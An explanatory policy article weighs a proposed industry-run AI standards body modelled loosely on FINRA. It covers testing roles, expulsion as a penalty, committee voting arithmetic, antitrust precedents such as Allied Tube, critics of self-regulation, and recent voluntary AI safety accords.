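The working group has not decided whether the new body should run tests itself. The US government already has a testing centre in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Some members of the group doubt that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complicated tests and want to supplement its work. CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* that its director left in July.

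CAISI could sensibly run the tests that depend on classified knowledge, such as those for nuclear weapons, while the private body pays for large, frequent tests of everything else. Hassabis argued that industry would have to provide most of the money because the work needs scarce experts and a lot of computing power.

### What FINRA has that the plan lacks

FINRA writes rules for brokers, licenses them, watches the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private nonprofit funded by its members' fees and overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government regulator.

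| | FINRA | The planned AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | The law requires it of almost every firm that trades securities for the American public | Undecided |
| Rules | The SEC must approve most of them | No government oversight at the start |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out |
| Appeals | To the SEC and then the courts | Not set out |
| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly industry, in Hassabis's proposal |

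FINRA's strongest penalty is expulsion, which takes away most of a broker's business because the law then bars it from dealing with the public. A developer expelled from a voluntary AI body could keep selling its models and would lose only some reputation. In the safeguard game, a company keeps to a safeguard only if the penalty for skipping it is greater than 1. Expulsion might meet that threshold if large buyers, insurers or cloud providers dealt only with members, but not otherwise.

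The small number of members also makes expulsion a financial problem. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one without much effect on its budget. If three AI companies shared the costs equally, expelling one would remove a third of the income.

Government supervision can also delay rule changes. After the SEC publishes a rule proposed by FINRA, it can take up to 240 days to decide on the proposal, nearly as long as the default periods at ISO and IEC. An AI body under the same procedure would struggle to keep its tests current. It could reduce the problem by asking the government to approve general duties and changing the tests itself. Supervision doesn't guarantee that misconduct will be caught, since both FINRA and the SEC failed to detect Bernard Madoff's fraud for years.

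### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI already have a joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum has published guidance on testing and safety frameworks, and helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

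This is useful work, but the Forum does not certify models or punish members. More than three years after it began, its founders still use different thresholds and tests. That is fairly weak evidence against the new plan, since the Forum was never meant to enforce anything, but it does suggest that putting the leading companies in one organisation is not enough to produce a common standard. A person who worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new bodies mainly to answer public concern.

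### Would three companies agree faster?

A committee of three should agree sooner than a committee of hundreds, but the voting rule matters as much as the size. As an invented example, suppose a committee produces a new draft every two months and each member independently has an 80 percent chance of accepting it.

| Members | Votes needed | Chance that a draft passes | Average time to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
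| 3 | 3 | 51% | 3.9 months |
| 3 | 2 | 90% | 2.2 months |
| 10 | 10 | 11% | 18.6 months |
| 10 | 7 | 88% | 2.3 months |

A committee of ten that needs seven votes is faster here than a committee of three that needs all three, so the founders would not have to exclude others to act quickly. But a company that loses a vote can leave a voluntary body, so the three founders are likely to need unanimity on anything expensive, regardless of their formal voting rules.

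The founders may also agree more slowly than their number suggests, because each already has its own tests and thresholds and a vested interest in keeping them. In the earlier example with hidden quality, adding a third company nearly doubled the average length of the argument. But the founders have some reasons to hurry. AI agents have broken into other organisations' systems in a series of incidents, and the companies may lose customers or face stricter laws if they wait.

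### Companies outside the room

Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations. The new body would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluating, so its standards could later apply to these developers too. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea.

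In the safeguard game, a company outside the agreement gains most when everyone inside it follows the rules. How much this matters depends on how far behind the outsider is. DeepSeek's models took almost a year to pass GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. If every outsider were that far behind, the founders could all spend an extra three months on testing and still be ahead. This is the best argument for starting with only the leaders, but it fails as soon as one outsider is close enough to overtake them.

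A standard could also shut out other developers. For example, it might require developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release. Anthropic and OpenAI can do this with a model that runs on servers they control, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The rule might be good for both safety and the founders' sales. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

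Government secrecy can exclude smaller developers too, because a company can't prepare for rules it isn't allowed to read. A White House meeting with leading companies in August produced a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy afterwards.

An open committee avoids some of this. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people from industry, government, academia and civil society to join a new effort in June. The effort works by consensus and will probably be slower, though it could save time by starting from the three companies' published text. Philips and Sony did something similar when they published the compact disc specification before the standards conference met.

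### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Courts treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal almost automatically, but they judge most technical standards by their effects. A shared method for testing models is therefore fairly safe legally, while an agreement among rivals not to release models before a certain date looks much more like a limit on output.

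Good intentions may not protect the companies from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had barred its members from competitive bidding and defended the ban by arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court ruled that companies and professionals cannot defend such a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

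A standards body can also get into legal trouble by excluding a competitor's product. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic conduit. Plastic conduit lost the vote, 394 to 390. The Supreme Court ruled against Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel conduit.

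A 2004 law reduces this risk for standards bodies that are open and balanced, decide by consensus and allow appeals. The law protects the body but not the companies that take part. Three rivals meeting privately would probably not qualify, so the small, closed membership that makes a committee fast also increases its legal risk.

On 18 September 2026, three days after OpenAI confirmed the talks, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers would have to prove that the leaders made an agreement, since people can voice similar opinions without one. Minutes of a private standards body could give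 future plaintiffs more evidence of an agreement.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety work didn't need to wait for one. The Forum's agreement to share information supports Altman's view, at least for exchanging warnings. Amodei's case is stronger when companies want to delay releases together.

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Federal antitrust agencies gave similar guidance in 2014, when they said that companies could generally share information about cyber threats without breaking the law. With guidance, the three companies would know which discussions the government considers safe, but guidance would not protect an agreement on prices. It also does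 not bind private plaintiffs, so it could not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit. FINRA faces less antitrust risk because the SEC supervises its rules, and courts have held that such supervision can displace antitrust law. A private AI body would start without that protection.

### Is self-regulation better than waiting?

Critics mostly object to companies having the final say. Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...* that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. ARI, an advocacy group, accepts in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that federal rules should draw on developers' expertise, but it wants mandatory standards that government ultimately sets. It points out that developers have weakened their own safety commitments over the past year.

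The public seems to want more than voluntary rules. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 57 percent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 percent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. Austin objects that a few executives and officials are making decisions about AI governance without political accountability.

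Supporters can reply that the government has already had a chance to act. The executive order stalled, CAISI lost its director and the White House reportedly told the companies to go first. A private body could begin comparing tests within months. This is a good reason to start without the government, but not to leave it out permanently. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that the success of a FINRA-style regulator would depend on early design choices. One useful choice would be to publish the standards and test results from the beginning, so that a later regulator could adopt what worked.

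The private body also risks making a law less likely, because politicians can say that companies are already dealing with the problem. Trump has come close to saying this. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump said AI companies should police themselves.

### Broader agreements that require less

The accord Trump was describing has more members than the planned body. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. It calls for four layers of control: safeguards on the models, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

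Zuckerberg and Huang both signed, although they had reportedly opposed a new regulator. They may have found the accord easier to accept because it creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord requires an auditor but does not specify the test or the passing score. The regular meetings could settle those details, but they include companies that may prefer to have no norm and would lose little from delay.

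Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the broader Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November (The Next Web, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Because several such agreements overlap, a company that dislikes a demanding standard in one can point to its membership of another.
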